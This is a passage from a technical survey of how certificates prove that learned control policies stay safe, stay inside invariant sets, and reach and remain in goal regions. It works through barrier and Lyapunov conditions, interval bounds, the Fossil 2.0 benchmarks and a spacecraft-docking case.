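The third condition, however, is slightly too weak. Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, notes that it is known to be unsound and that the inequality must be strict. For example, let dx/dt = 1 and B(x) = x³, with the start at −1 and every state from 1 upward unsafe. B is zero only at x = 0, where dB/dt = 3x² = 0, so all three conditions hold. Yet the state reaches the unsafe set after two units of time. Requiring dB/dt < 0 wherever B = 0 repairs the argument. Prajna and Jadbabaie also give a second version that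 repairs it by requiring dB/dt ≤ 0 at every state. This version is more restrictive, but any weighted average of two functions that satisfy it also satisfies it, so convex optimization can be used to search for one.

In discrete time, the counterpart of the third condition is that B(F(x)) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0, which is the one-step test for the set {B ≤ 0}. Many authors use the stronger condition B(F(x)) ≤ B(x) at every state, which makes the search for B simpler but is harder to satisfy when the policy hovers near the goal. In the running example, |x| − 0.0495 fails the stronger condition at x = 0.001, where the distance from zero rises, although the set |x| ≤ 0.0495 is invariant. The function max(|x|, 0.0495) − 0.0495, which is flat on that set, passes, but a search restricted to low-degree polynomials would not find it.

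Finding B is the hard part. Prajna and Jadbabaie's method applies to polynomial systems and polynomial barriers, and a ReLU policy is not a polynomial. An unreliable method can still be used to propose B, as long as the final check is reliable. In *BarrierBench*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) had language models propose barriers for 100 systems with one to eight state variables. They discarded proposals that failed at any of 5,000 sampled points and used solvers to check the rest. With Claude Sonnet 4, a single prompt gave valid barriers for 41 systems. Adding a store of solved examples and feedback from failed checks raised this to 90. For 68 of the 100 systems, the model designed the controller along with the barrier, which isn't possible with a fixed policy.

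One of their systems shows how little a valid barrier can reveal about closeness. It has two state variables and obeys

x₁(k+1) = −0.01x₂(k), x₂(k+1) = 0.01x₁(k),

so each step turns the state by 90 degrees and brings it a hundred times closer to zero. The starting states are at most 0.68 from zero, and after one step the state is within 0.0068. The barrier that the model found is x₁² + x₂² − 0.5. It is correct, and it proves that the state stays within 0.707 of zero, which was already true of every starting state. The same barrier would be valid for a controller that left the state where it was.

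### Disturbances and the converse theorem

An invariant set may have no margin for error. In the running example, the state 0.001 lands exactly on the edge of [−0.0495, 0.0495], and a rounding error could put it outside. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022), in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions*, note that some safe systems become unsafe under every perturbation, however small.

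The robust version of invariance, as Liu defines it, allows a disturbance d(k) of size at most δ at every step:

x(k+1) = F(x(k)) + d(k), ‖d(k)‖ ≤ δ.

S is δ-robustly invariant if disturbances of size at most δ per step cannot drive the state out of it. The one-step test then requires F(S), enlarged by δ in every direction, to fit inside S. In the example, the smallest such interval has half-width 0.0495 + δ when δ is small, so [−0.05, 0.05] remains invariant under disturbances of up to 0.0005.

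If a verifier fails to find a barrier, one may or may not exist. A converse theorem guarantees that a certificate exists whenever the property being certified holds. Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, proved an early converse theorem for continuous time without disturbances. They assume that some function strictly decreases along every trajectory in the region. This rules out an equilibrium there, and also an oscillation, because no function can decrease all the way around a cycle. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to a region in which a policy settles, although Prajna and Rantzer suggest cutting out a neighborhood of the equilibrium.

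Liu's theorem has no such restriction. It instead assumes a margin, meaning that no disturbance of size up to δ can drive the state from the starting set W to an unsafe state. Let Ω be the set of all states reachable from W under such disturbances, together with its boundary. Suppose Ω does not intersect the unsafe set or its boundary, and either Ω is bounded or the slope of F is bounded everywhere. Then for every δ′ smaller than δ, there is a barrier that tolerates disturbances of size δ′.

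The proof uses the margin between the two disturbance bounds, δ − δ′. A trajectory that starts just outside Ω and meets disturbances of at most δ′ is close to one that starts inside Ω. The margin is large enough to cover the gap between them, so the trajectory is inside Ω from the next step on. Ω therefore attracts nearby trajectories, and there is a Lyapunov function that is zero on Ω and decreases along trajectories outside it. This function is the barrier, up to sign and a constant.

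So robust safety implies a kind of convergence, but only to Ω, which contains every starting state. For W = [−1, 1] in the running example, Ω extends to at least 1, and the theorem gives no information about the goal. The result is sharper if W contains only the goal. With δ = 0.0004, Ω is then [−0.0499, 0.0499], which matches the worst case found earlier for a force of that size. Trajectories that start slightly outside this interval enter it if the disturbances are slightly smaller than 0.0004.

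In discrete time, a safe system has a barrier even without a margin. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states that a system is safe if and only if it has a barrier. If B may be any function, one such barrier is 0 at every reachable state and 1 everywhere else, but writing it down requires knowing which states are reachable. So a fixed policy that is safe has a barrier, but it may not have one simple enough to find and check.

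### Looking several steps ahead

Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025) explain in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* that a property that holds at every reachable state is often not inductive, which means it fails the one-step test. The candidate set S may also contain states that no trajectory from the starting set reaches, and one of these may lead out of S.

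In the running example, let S be the states at distances between 0.03 and 0.034 from zero, and suppose trajectories start at distances between 0.032 and 0.034. These trajectories never leave S, but S fails the one-step test because a state at distance 0.03 moves to distance 0.035.

A K-inductive barrier relaxes the test by looking at K steps in a row. In the form that Alavi and colleagues use, the first K states of every trajectory must lie in S, and

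if x, F(x), …, Fᴷ⁻¹(x) are all in S, then Fᴷ(x) is in S,

where Fᴷ means F applied K times. With K = 1 this is the ordinary test. With K = 2 it succeeds in the example. If a state and its successor are both in S, the state is at least 0.032 from zero, so its successor is between 0.033 and 0.034 away and the state after that between 0.033 and 0.0335. The troublesome state at 0.03 drops out because its successor is not in S.

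*Verification of Quantum Circuits through Barrier Certificates using a Scenario Approach* (2025) uses a related definition, in which the barrier certificate B may rise by a small amount ε in a single step as long as it does not rise over k steps. A gap of more than kε between the values of B at starting and unsafe states prevents a trajectory from reaching an unsafe state within those k steps.

These relaxations do not help with the interval [−0.04, 0.04]. As with the ultimate bound, a trajectory that starts close enough to zero can stay inside for any number of steps before it jumps to 0.0495, so no K is enough. K-induction can discard states that no trajectory visits, but it can't discard the states close to zero, because trajectories can start there. A larger K also means the verifier must bound F applied K times, and bounds usually get looser with each application.

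### How loose bounds enlarge the provable set

The one-step test is exact, but a verifier can rarely compute F(S) exactly. Instead, it computes a larger set guaranteed to contain F(S) and checks whether this set fits inside S. The simplest way to compute such a set is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval and tracks its lower and upper bounds through the calculation.

Apply this to [−r, r] in the running example, with the closed loop written as 0.5x − 0.05·clip(1000x, −1, 1). The first term lies between −0.5r and 0.5r, the second between −0.05 and 0.05. Their difference therefore lies within

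±(0.5r + 0.05),

which fits inside [−r, r] only if r is at least 0.1. So interval arithmetic on the whole interval can prove [−0.1, 0.1] and nothing smaller, although the true successors of that interval are all within 0.0495. The calculation treats the two terms as independent and adds their worst cases, just as the inequality with the constant c did when it gave the same 0.1.

Splitting the interval at −0.001 and 0.001, the kinks where the policy's clip reaches its limits, gives three pieces. Between 0.001 and r the clip is exactly 1, so the next state is 0.5x − 0.05, which lies between −0.0495 and 0.5r − 0.05. The left piece is the mirror image of this one. On the middle piece the next state is −49.5x, which stays within ±0.0495. The next states from all three pieces fit inside [−0.0495, 0.0495], so splitting at the kinks recovers the exact answer.

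This works only if the verifier combines 0.5x and −50x into −49.5x before it bounds the middle piece. If it bounds the two terms separately, it gets 0.0005 + 0.05 = 0.0505. It can make up for this by splitting the middle piece further, for example into ten, which lowers the bound to 0.0496.

Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, prove a general result of this kind for the related problem of whether a freely chosen action can keep the state in the set. If a state's successor lies strictly inside the set, then every sufficiently small box around that state passes the interval test. This condition fails at r = 0.0495, where the successor of 0.001 lies on the edge of the set, and splitting without combining the terms would go on forever, whereas it finishes at r = 0.0496.

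The proof also fails if the verifier bounds the action first and then inserts this bound into the plant, 1.2x + u. The term 1.2x lies within ±1.2r and the action within ±(0.7r + 0.05), so the bound on the next state is ±(1.9r + 0.05). This is larger than r for every r, so the verifier cannot prove that any interval is invariant. The policy stabilizes the plant because −0.7x cancels most of 1.2x, and bounding the two terms separately discards this cancellation.

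| How the verifier bounds the next state | Smallest provable r |
|---|---|
| Plant and policy separately | none |
| Closed loop, whole interval at once | 0.1 |
| Split at the kinks, terms bounded separately | 0.0505 |
| The same, with the middle piece cut into ten | 0.0496 |
| Split at the kinks, terms combined | 0.0495 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, only the last two rows give a proof. The policy is the same in all five.

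Tighter bounds take more computation. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) compares the main families. Interval bounds are the quickest to compute. Linear bound propagation carries a lower and an upper linear function of the input through the network, so it keeps track of the cancellation. If the action lies between −0.7x − 0.05 and −0.7x + 0.05, substituting it into the plant gives 0.5x ± 0.05, which again gives the interval [−0.1, 0.1]. Taylor models and other polynomial approximations are tighter still, but slower.

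A proven invariant set can also be used to find a smaller one. If F(S) lies in S, then F(F(S)) lies in F(S), so F(S) is invariant too. In the running example, the exact images of [−1, 1] have half-widths 0.45, 0.175 and 0.0495, and then stop shrinking. The interval bound 0.5r + 0.05 instead gives half-widths of 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125, which approach 0.1. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, do the equivalent in continuous time. From one proven box they obtain a nested family of invariant boxes that converges to a final box. Every trajectory from the first box also converges to the final one, which invariance alone does not guarantee. The size of the final box again depends on the bounds.

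A box needs no splitting if the closed loop is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable never lowers any variable of the next state. A box with lowest corner a and highest corner b then maps to states between F(a) and F(b), so the test needs only two evaluations of F. Alavi and colleagues use monotonicity to certify systems with up to 13,659 state variables. But the closed loop is not monotone if the policy overshoots its goal. In the running example, raising the state from 0 to 0.001 lowers the next state from 0 to −0.0495.

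### Invariant sets for policies that nobody may change

Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider a fixed policy. In their scenario, a vendor submits a controller to an authority for certification, and the authority cannot change the network. They treat the plant and the policy as one function and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether every input in a box gives an output in the same box. If the verifier returns "true", the box is invariant.

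Boxes are seldom invariant, though. If a box bounds a pendulum's angle and speed, a pendulum at the corner where both are largest is still moving outward, so it will swing past the box's edge a moment later. The box can be invariant only if the controller reverses the motion within a single step. Any machine whose state includes positions and speeds has this problem.

Song and colleagues therefore change the coordinates. They train an invertible neural network T, which assigns to each state a point in a second space of the same dimension and can be run backward without loss. In the new space they fix a cube that extends from −1 to 1 in every direction, and they adjust T until the cube appears to be invariant. The policy stays as it is. The closed loop in the new coordinates is

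z(k+1) = T(F(T⁻¹(z(k)))),

and α,β-CROWN checks whether this function maps the cube into itself. If it does, the curved set T⁻¹(cube) is invariant in the original coordinates. A state x in this set has T(x) in the cube, so T(F(x)) is in the cube as well, and F(x) is back in the set.

Training penalizes points of the cube whose trajectories leave a cube 99.5 percent of the size within three steps. This margin allows for some looseness in the verifier's bounds. The training points include random points from the interior and boundary, points that an optimizer finds to stray farthest, and boundary points that caused problems earlier. Another penalty keeps the center of the set near an expert-chosen point. Sampling only guides the training, and the verifier provides the proof. If the verifier returns "false" or "unknown", the procedure reports failure, but the policy may still have an invariant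 set.

They tested the method on 45 policies that they had trained with standard reinforcement-learning software:

| Plant | State variables | Neurons per policy | Policies | Sets found | Sets found by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 128 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 128 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Planar vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 24 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Song and colleagues' chart shows that the new method was also faster on all 40 pendulum and cart-and-pole policies. The baseline was faster on the five aircraft policies, partly because it failed quickly.

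The success rate is impressive, but the baseline was at a disadvantage. It is the method of Yang, Dai and colleagues, which normally adjusts the controller and a Lyapunov function together, but here the controller was frozen. Freezing it also makes the proof harder, because a Lyapunov function requires convergence to the goal. If a policy settles slightly to one side, no Lyapunov function for the goal exists and the baseline must fail, however good its search. Song and colleagues do not report where their policies settle, so it is unclear how many of the 45 failures have this cause. Harapanahalli and colleagues' test would be a closer match because it also takes the controller as given, but it only checks a candidate set supplied to it.

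### Are these sets close to the goal?

Song and colleagues wanted large sets because they allow more starting states. For the pendulum, the median set spans 0.82 radians in angle and 3.1 radians per second in speed. A set of that size centered on the upright position keeps the pendulum within about 24 degrees of upright. For the cart and pole, the median spans are 1.9 in position and 0.63 radians in pole angle, or about 18 degrees to either side. By comparison, the limits in Xu and Tran's reward were 0.2 metres and 0.2 radians. Sets as large as Song and colleagues' show that the pendulum does not fall over, but not that it settles near the goal.

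The aircraft sets are much smaller by volume, between 0.008 and 0.013, or about 0.02 percent of the volume the experts preferred. But volume is a poor measure of closeness in six dimensions. The median spans are between 1.0 and 2.4 in five of the variables and 0.29 in the sixth. A box with these spans has a volume of about 4.2, and the invariant set fills only about 0.3 percent of it because the set is thin and slanted. In three of the six variables, its median span is still at least as wide as the experts asked for.

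These spans are also estimates. Song and colleagues prove that each set is invariant, but they measure its extent by sampling points, and the set may extend farther than any sampled point. Proving that the set stays close to the goal would require one more query to the verifier, for an upper bound on the distance from the goal over all of T⁻¹(cube).

Between samples, the real plant moves while the controller holds its last action, so Song and colleagues add a margin to the invariant set. If a box E contains every possible difference between the state during a sampling period and the state at the start of that period, then the continuous trajectory stays in the invariant set enlarged by E. For many physical plants, E shrinks to zero as the sampling period does. Song and colleagues give no value of E for their testbeds and suggest ignoring it when the period is short enough. That may be reasonable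 for a set 24 degrees wide on each side. But with a period of, say, 0.05 seconds, a pendulum moving at 1.5 radians per second turns about 4 degrees between samples, which would matter a great deal if the tolerance were one degree.

A user could ask the method for a smaller set, because the expert's preferred widths are an input. Narrower widths would steer training toward a set closer to the goal. That set must still contain the region where its own trajectories settle and leave enough room for the verifier's bounds. The experiments do not include this case. Even a successful proof would cover only trajectories that start inside the small set. Proving that trajectories from farther out reach it requires a different certificate.

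## Which certificates prove that a policy reaches the goal region and stays there?

Reaching the goal region and staying there are separate properties, and a paper that verifies a learned controller may prove only one of them.

### Three similar properties

Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, define a family of such properties, with a certificate for each. Their framework is the basis of Fossil 2.0, a program that searches for certificates and proves them correct. The definitions use a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states, a goal set G and a final set R. G lies inside R, and R contains no unsafe states. The full requirement is that for every x(0) in the starting set there is a time T such that

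x(T) ∈ G, x(t) is safe for all t ≤ T, and x(t) ∈ R for all t ≥ T.

This property is called reach-avoid-remain if the user specifies both G and R, and reach-and-stay-while-avoid if the user specifies only R and accepts any G inside it. Without the clause about R, the property is reach-while-avoid, which puts no condition on the state after T. Edwards and colleagues point out that a trajectory may then leave G and even become unsafe.

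In the running example, suppose that trajectories start in [−1, 1] and that the goal region is [−0.04, 0.04]. After two steps the state is at most 0.175 from zero. If it is within 0.04 of zero by then, it has reached the goal region. Otherwise its distance d from zero is between 0.04 and 0.175, and the next distance, |0.5d − 0.05|, is at most 0.0375. Every trajectory therefore reaches the goal region by step 3.

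Some of them leave it again. A trajectory that starts at 0.102 continues

0.102 → 0.001 → −0.0495 → 0.02525 → −0.0374.

The state is inside [−0.04, 0.04] at step 1, outside at step 2 and back inside at step 3, so the interval passes the reach test but fails the stay test.

The slightly larger region [−0.05, 0.05] passes both. As calculated earlier, every trajectory from [−1, 1] is within 0.0495 of zero from step 3 onward, so it reaches the region by then and stays there. The example also has the reach-avoid-remain property with G = [−0.04, 0.04] and R = [−0.05, 0.05], because every trajectory comes within 0.04 of the goal and from then on stays within 0.05 of it.

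As with ultimate boundedness, it matters whether T may depend on the trajectory. Read literally, the definition above allows this, so even [−0.04, 0.04] has the reach-and-stay property, because every trajectory eventually settles within 0.034 of zero. If one T must work for all starting states, [−0.04, 0.04] no longer has the property, because the excursion to 0.0495 can come arbitrarily late. An engineer who wants to know when the machine will be ready needs this stricter version, which the certificates below prove.

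Stability with respect to a region predates neural certificates. Andreas Podelski and Silke Wagner proposed it in 2006 for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switching, such as a thermostat heating a room. They call a system stable with respect to a region if every trajectory eventually stays in the region for good. A thermostat never holds a room at exactly 20 degrees, but it can satisfy this definition for the region from 19 to 21. In 2010 Stefan Ratschan and Zhikun She published a method for computing Lyapunov-like functions that have to decrease only outside a target region. The method searches for polynomial functions and applies to plants with polynomial equations, so it doesn't cover a ReLU policy.

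### How a certificate proves arrival

In continuous time, a reach-while-avoid certificate is a smooth function V, together with a number γ > 0, such that

- V(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state,
- V(x) > 0 on the edge of the safe set,
- dV/dt ≤ −γ at every safe state outside G where V(x) ≤ 0.

A trajectory starts with V at or below zero, and V falls as long as the trajectory is outside G. The trajectory therefore cannot cross the edge of the safe set, where V is positive. Edwards and colleagues assume that the safe set is closed and bounded, so V has a lowest value m on it. If the trajectory stayed outside G, V would fall at a rate of at least γ and drop below m after time |m|/γ, which is impossible. So the trajectory must enter G by then, and this time limit is the same for every starting point.

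The minimum rate γ is needed because dV/dt < 0 alone does not prove that the state reaches the goal region. For example, suppose the closed loop is dx/dt = −(x − 0.05), the goal region is [−0.05, 0.05], and the state starts at 1. The function V = x − 1 decreases at every state above 0.05, but the state only approaches 0.05 and never reaches it. A policy whose offset equals the tolerance would behave this way.

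Unlike a Lyapunov function, V need not be zero at the goal or positive elsewhere, and it need not decrease inside G. Because it need not decrease there, V can exist for a policy that never comes to rest, but it also proves nothing about what the policy does once the state is in G.

### Adding permanence

To prove reach-and-stay, Edwards and colleagues put R in the place of G in these conditions and add a level β < 0 such that

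- V(x) > β on the edge of R,
- dV/dt ≤ −γ at every state in R where V(x) ≥ β.

Let K be the part of R where V is at most β. A trajectory in K cannot reach the edge of R, because V is greater than β there. V also cannot rise above β, because it is decreasing whenever it equals β. K is therefore invariant. Outside K, V decreases along the trajectory at a rate of at least γ, so the trajectory enters K within time |m|/γ and stays in R from then on.

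If the policy settles in an oscillation, the oscillation must pass through K, since V cannot decrease all the way around a cycle. R must contain K with some margin. The user chooses R, but the size and shape of K depend on the V that the search finds. Fossil looks for β only after verifying the conditions that do not involve it, and resumes training if no value works.

The reach-avoid-remain certificate divides the work between two functions. One is a reach-while-avoid certificate for G. The other is a function B with

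- B(x) ≤ 0 at every state in G,
- B(x) > 0 on the edge of R,
- dB/dt < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

This is a barrier certificate that treats G as the starting set and the edge of R as unsafe. It needs to decrease only where it is zero, so the state may move freely at lower levels. Edwards and colleagues chose two functions because they are easier to find than a single function that does both jobs. The pair also suits a policy like the one in the running example, which comes very close to the goal and then moves out a little.

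Edwards and colleagues discuss proving that an oscillating policy converges to the oscillation itself, but leave this out because the certificate would have to match the oscillation's exact location, which is seldom known beforehand. For reach-and-stay, it is enough that R contains the oscillation and that V can separate the two.

### The same proof in discrete time

Several of these conditions apply on the boundary of a set, which a discrete-time trajectory can jump over, so Edwards and colleagues restrict their certificates to continuous time. *Fossil 2.0* (2023), the paper on the tool, mentions discrete-time support for Lyapunov and barrier functions.

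Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, give a discrete-time version of the arrival certificate. For some numbers α > β and ε > 0, they require

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state,
- V(x) − V(F(x)) ≥ ε at every state outside the goal region where V(x) ≤ β,
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.

The decrease condition compares each state with its actual successor, so it also covers jumps. From a state with V at most β, the next state has V at most β − ε. Every unsafe state has V of at least α, so the next state is safe. If ψ is the lowest value of V, the trajectory can take at most (β − ψ)/ε steps before it enters the goal region.

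In the running example, V = |x| is such a certificate for [−0.04, 0.04], with β = 1 and all states at distance 1.1 or more counted as unsafe. Outside the goal region, V falls by at least 0.01 per step, with the smallest drop just outside 0.04, where the next distance is about 0.03. The certificate therefore proves arrival within 1/0.01 = 100 steps, although 3 are enough. The bound is loose because it uses the smallest drop for every step, while a state at 1 moves inward by 0.55.

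A V that counts steps gives the exact answer. For the goal region [−0.05, 0.05], let V be

| Distance from zero | V |
|---|---|
| up to 0.05 | 0 |
| above 0.05, up to 0.2 | 1 |
| above 0.2, up to 0.5 | 2 |
| above 0.5, up to 1.1 | 3 |

with V = 4 beyond 1.1. Each step from outside the goal region moves the state up at least one row of the table. With β = 3 and ε = 1, the bound is three steps.

V = |x| is a correct certificate for reaching [−0.04, 0.04] even though the state 0.001 jumps out of that region, because the certificate places no condition on the successor of 0.001. Proving that the policy stays there takes a separate check. If the goal region also passes the one-step invariance test, the two results together prove reach-and-stay with the same deadline. If it fails, a larger invariant set around it may still give a reach-avoid-remain proof.

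### What Fossil 2.0 has proved

Fossil represents V as a small neural network and trains it on sampled states. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any numbers satisfy a set of formulas, then searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. If it finds one, Fossil adds that state and others near it to the samples and trains again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. One of the solvers, dReal, can return a false counterexample when a condition holds by a very small margin, so the search may never finish, but any proof it produces is correct.

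Edwards and colleagues ran each of their benchmarks ten times. Twelve of them concern arrival with or without permanence:

| Property | Controller | State variables | Mean time in seconds | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-while-avoid | fixed | 2 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Reach-while-avoid | fixed | 3 | 14.1 | 9 |
| Reach-while-avoid | learned | 2 | 6.8 | 10 |
| Reach-while-avoid | learned | 3 | 16.1 | 8 |
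| Reach-while-avoid | learned | 2 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Reach-and-stay | fixed | 2 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Reach-and-stay | fixed | 3 | 27.1 | 10 |
| Reach-and-stay | fixed | 2 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Reach-and-stay | learned | 2 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Reach-and-stay | learned | 2 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Reach-avoid-remain | fixed | 2 | 24.7 | 10 |
| Reach-avoid-remain | learned | 2 | 27.0 | 10 |

The times include training and verification. Proving that the policy stays in the goal region, as well as reaching it, does not seem to add much time when a single V covers both. On the plant with two state variables in the first row, the arrival certificate took 1.8 seconds and the reach-and-stay certificate took 1.3, with the same starting set and target of ±0.05 in each variable.

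Six of the twelve benchmarks held the controller fixed. Each fixed controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, a classical controller whose action is a matrix times the state, rather than a neural network. The controllers that Fossil learned in the other six were also linear. The six benchmarks with fixed controllers involve only three closed loops. In all three, the eigenvalues of the linearized equations show that the goal is an asymptotically stable equilibrium, so a Lyapunov function exists near it. The benchmarks show that the method works and is fast on small problems, but they do not test it on a policy that settles near the goal without reaching it.

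In one pair of benchmarks, Edwards and colleagues compare a fixed and a learned controller for the same pendulum. All runs succeeded, and certification took 4.5 seconds for the fixed controller and 1.2 seconds for the learned one. They call these results very similar. A few seconds on one plant is weak evidence of how much harder it is to certify a policy that must stay fixed. Better evidence may be the effect of an extra training term that they use to turn the closed loop's motion toward the origin. Over the six benchmarks with learned controllers, it raised the success rate from 80 to 97 percent and cut the mean time from 10.6 to 7.1 seconds. This kind of help isn't available when the policy is fixed.

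SMT solvers scale poorly with the number of state variables, so larger plants are hard to verify with either kind of controller. Edwards and colleagues suggest replacing the solvers with verifiers made for neural networks, such as Marabou.

### When a certificate must exist

A policy may reach the goal region and stay there even if the search for a certificate fails. *Smooth Converse Lyapunov-Barrier Theorems for Asymptotic Stability with Safety Constraints* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in continuous time, a certificate exists whenever this property survives small disturbances.

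They let an unknown disturbance of size at most δ act on the system at every moment. Suppose that even so, every trajectory from the starting set avoids the unsafe states, is in the target by some common time T and stays there. The target must be closed and bounded, and the unsafe set closed and separate from it. Then for every δ′ smaller than δ there is a smooth function V, defined on an open set D that contains all starting states and no unsafe ones, such that

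- V is zero on some closed and bounded set A inside the target and positive elsewhere,
- V grows without limit toward the edge of D,
- dV/dt ≤ −V under every disturbance of size at most δ′.

This single function proves both convergence and safety. V shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ᵗ, so the state approaches A. Because V stays finite, the state never reaches the edge of D, so it never enters the unsafe states beyond that edge.

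The set A consists of the states in the target from which no disturbance of size up to δ can ever drive the system out of the target. It is not empty, because every trajectory from the starting set is in it from time T onward. A is invariant by construction, but a Lyapunov function for A also requires that A attract the states around it.

Meng and colleagues derive this from the gap between δ′ and δ, using the same argument Liu used for barriers. A is therefore asymptotically stable under the smaller disturbances, so V exists by an established theorem.

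The running example shows the same pattern in discrete time. With a tolerance of 0.05 and disturbances of up to 0.0004, no state in [−0.05, 0.05] can ever leave, so A is the whole interval. The function

V(x) = max(|x| − 0.05, 0)

is zero on A, and from any start in [−1, 1] it at least halves at every step, even with these disturbances. No Lyapunov function exists for the goal in this example, but one exists for an interval around the goal.

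Without a margin the conclusion can fail. Meng and colleagues give the example

dx/dt = −x + x² + d, with |d| ≤ 0.25,

where trajectories start between −1 and −0.9, the target is [−0.25, 0.5], and states from 0.6 upward are unsafe. The worst disturbance is a constant 0.25, which turns the equation into dx/dt = (x − 0.5)². The state then creeps up toward 0.5 and never passes it, so every trajectory reaches the target and stays. But from a state just above 0.5, the same disturbance drives the system off to infinity. D is an open set that contains A, and A extends to 0.5, so D would have to include such states. V cannot decrease along a trajectory that escapes from D, so no V exists for disturbances of up to 0.25. If the limit is 0.24 instead, the worst case is dx/dt = (x − 0.4)(x − 0.6). This is negative between 0.4 and 0.6, so states just above 0.5 move back into the target, and V exists.

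A certificate can exist even without a margin. In the running example without disturbances, max(|x| − 0.0495, 0) works for the interval [−0.0495, 0.0495], although any disturbance, however small, could push the state out. The theorem also gives no method for finding V, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. If simulations show a fixed policy meeting its tolerance comfortably, a failed search for V is therefore weak evidence against the policy, because the chosen network may be unable to represent a suitable V or the verifier may be unable to check it.

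### Docking a spacecraft

The discrete-time conditions of Mandal and colleagues come from work on a harder problem than Fossil's benchmarks. A 12-kilogram spacecraft, with thrusters of at most 1 newton along each of two axes, has to reach another craft. Its speed must stay below about 0.2 metres per second, though the limit is slightly higher at greater distances. The goal region is a square 0.7 metres wide, centred on the other craft. The spacecraft starts at rest, and a starting region of [−3, 3] means both its coordinates are between −3 and 3 metres.

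Before settling on certificates, the researchers considered more direct methods. A verifier can chain one copy of the network for each time step, but in simulations the policies took about 50 steps or more to dock, too many for current verifiers. Another approach divides the state space into cells and records which cells the spacecraft can move to from each one. If these moves never form a cycle and never lead out of the region under study, the spacecraft must dock. In practice, cycles appeared even with small cells and a policy that docks, mainly because the spacecraft behaves irregularly at low speed near the docking region. A companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024), describes further reachability-based methods that also failed to give the desired guarantees.

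The policy they verified has two hidden layers of 20 neurons and the certificate has two of 30, the smallest sizes for which the search finished in a reasonable time. Standard reinforcement learning produced the initial policy. Policy and certificate then went through a loop like Fossil's, with Marabou as the verifier and a limit of 12 hours. Each time Marabou found a counterexample, training adjusted both the policy and the certificate. The proof therefore applies to the policy that came out of the loop, and it is little evidence of how often the initial policy could have passed unchanged.

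With the three conditions alone, the method succeeded in one of five trials for the starting region [−1, 1] and in none for the regions from [−2, 2] to [−5, 5]. Mandal and colleagues improved these results with filtering, which fixes the certificate's value at −10 in the goal region and 1.2 at unsafe states. The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, and the network only has to learn V for the remaining states. With filtering, the method succeeded in all five trials for both [−1, 1] and [−2, 2], and in two of five for [−3, 3]. For [−4, 4] and [−5, 5], every trial still ran out of time.

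Composing several certificates extends the guarantee to more starting states. The first policy and its certificate cover starts in [−3, 3]. A second policy, for starts in [−5, 5], only has to bring the spacecraft to a state that the first certificate covers, where the first policy takes over the docking. Five such stages reached [−11, 11], about 13 times the area of [−3, 3], in 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five trials at each stage.

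The composed controller switches between five policies, so the method as tested does not apply to a single fixed policy. But the proof does not require the policies to differ, so one could try to build a chain of certificates for the same policy, though Mandal and colleagues did not. Each certificate would cover starting states from which the policy reaches the previous certificate's region. The rows of the step-counting table for the running example form such a chain.

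These certificates prove that the spacecraft reaches the docking region but not that it stays there, because the decrease condition does not apply inside the region. That may be enough for docking if a latch then holds the two craft together, but it would not be enough for a spacecraft that has to keep its position.

Adding an invariance test could not have proved that the spacecraft stays in this goal region either. The region includes states at its edge in which the spacecraft is moving outward at 0.2 metres per second. With 1 newton of thrust on 12 kilograms, it needs about 0.24 metres to stop, so it overshoots the edge whatever the policy does. A reach-avoid-remain proof would suit the task better, with the square as G and R extending at least 0.24 metres beyond it on every side.

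The certificates also give no useful limit on how long the policy takes to reach the goal region. A small ε makes the decrease condition easier to satisfy, but it also raises the bound on the number of steps, (β − ψ)/ε. Mandal and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁷, so the bound allows ten million steps for every unit that V can fall. The simulated spacecraft docked after about 50 steps, but the proof establishes only that it docks eventually.

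### Later work

*Reach-while-avoid* sometimes includes staying in the goal set as well as reaching it. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, use the term this way for each member of a group of robots or vehicles. They train the controllers and certificates together. To prove that the system stays in the goal set, they show that it converges exponentially to an equilibrium inside the set. Some ball around the equilibrium fits inside the goal set, and stability keeps the state in that ball once it is close enough to the equilibrium. This argument doesn't apply to a policy that settles into an oscillation.

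Most verified certificates also assume a perfect model of the plant. If the real next state differs slightly from the modelled one, a decrease of 10⁻⁷ in the certificate's value could easily disappear. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses this weakness.

A docking proof with both permanence and a deadline appears in *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026). The spacecraft starts 1.1 to 1.3 metres from its target, and the tolerance r is 0.02, measured over position and velocity together. V shrinks by at least a factor ρ at each step. If c is the highest value of V at any start and V is at least α‖x‖², the state is within r of the target from step N onward, where N is the smallest n with

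ρⁿc ≤ αr².

The state stays in the goal region because V never rises again. The model uses the same linear approximation of orbital motion as Mandal and colleagues' model, but puts no limit on thrust.

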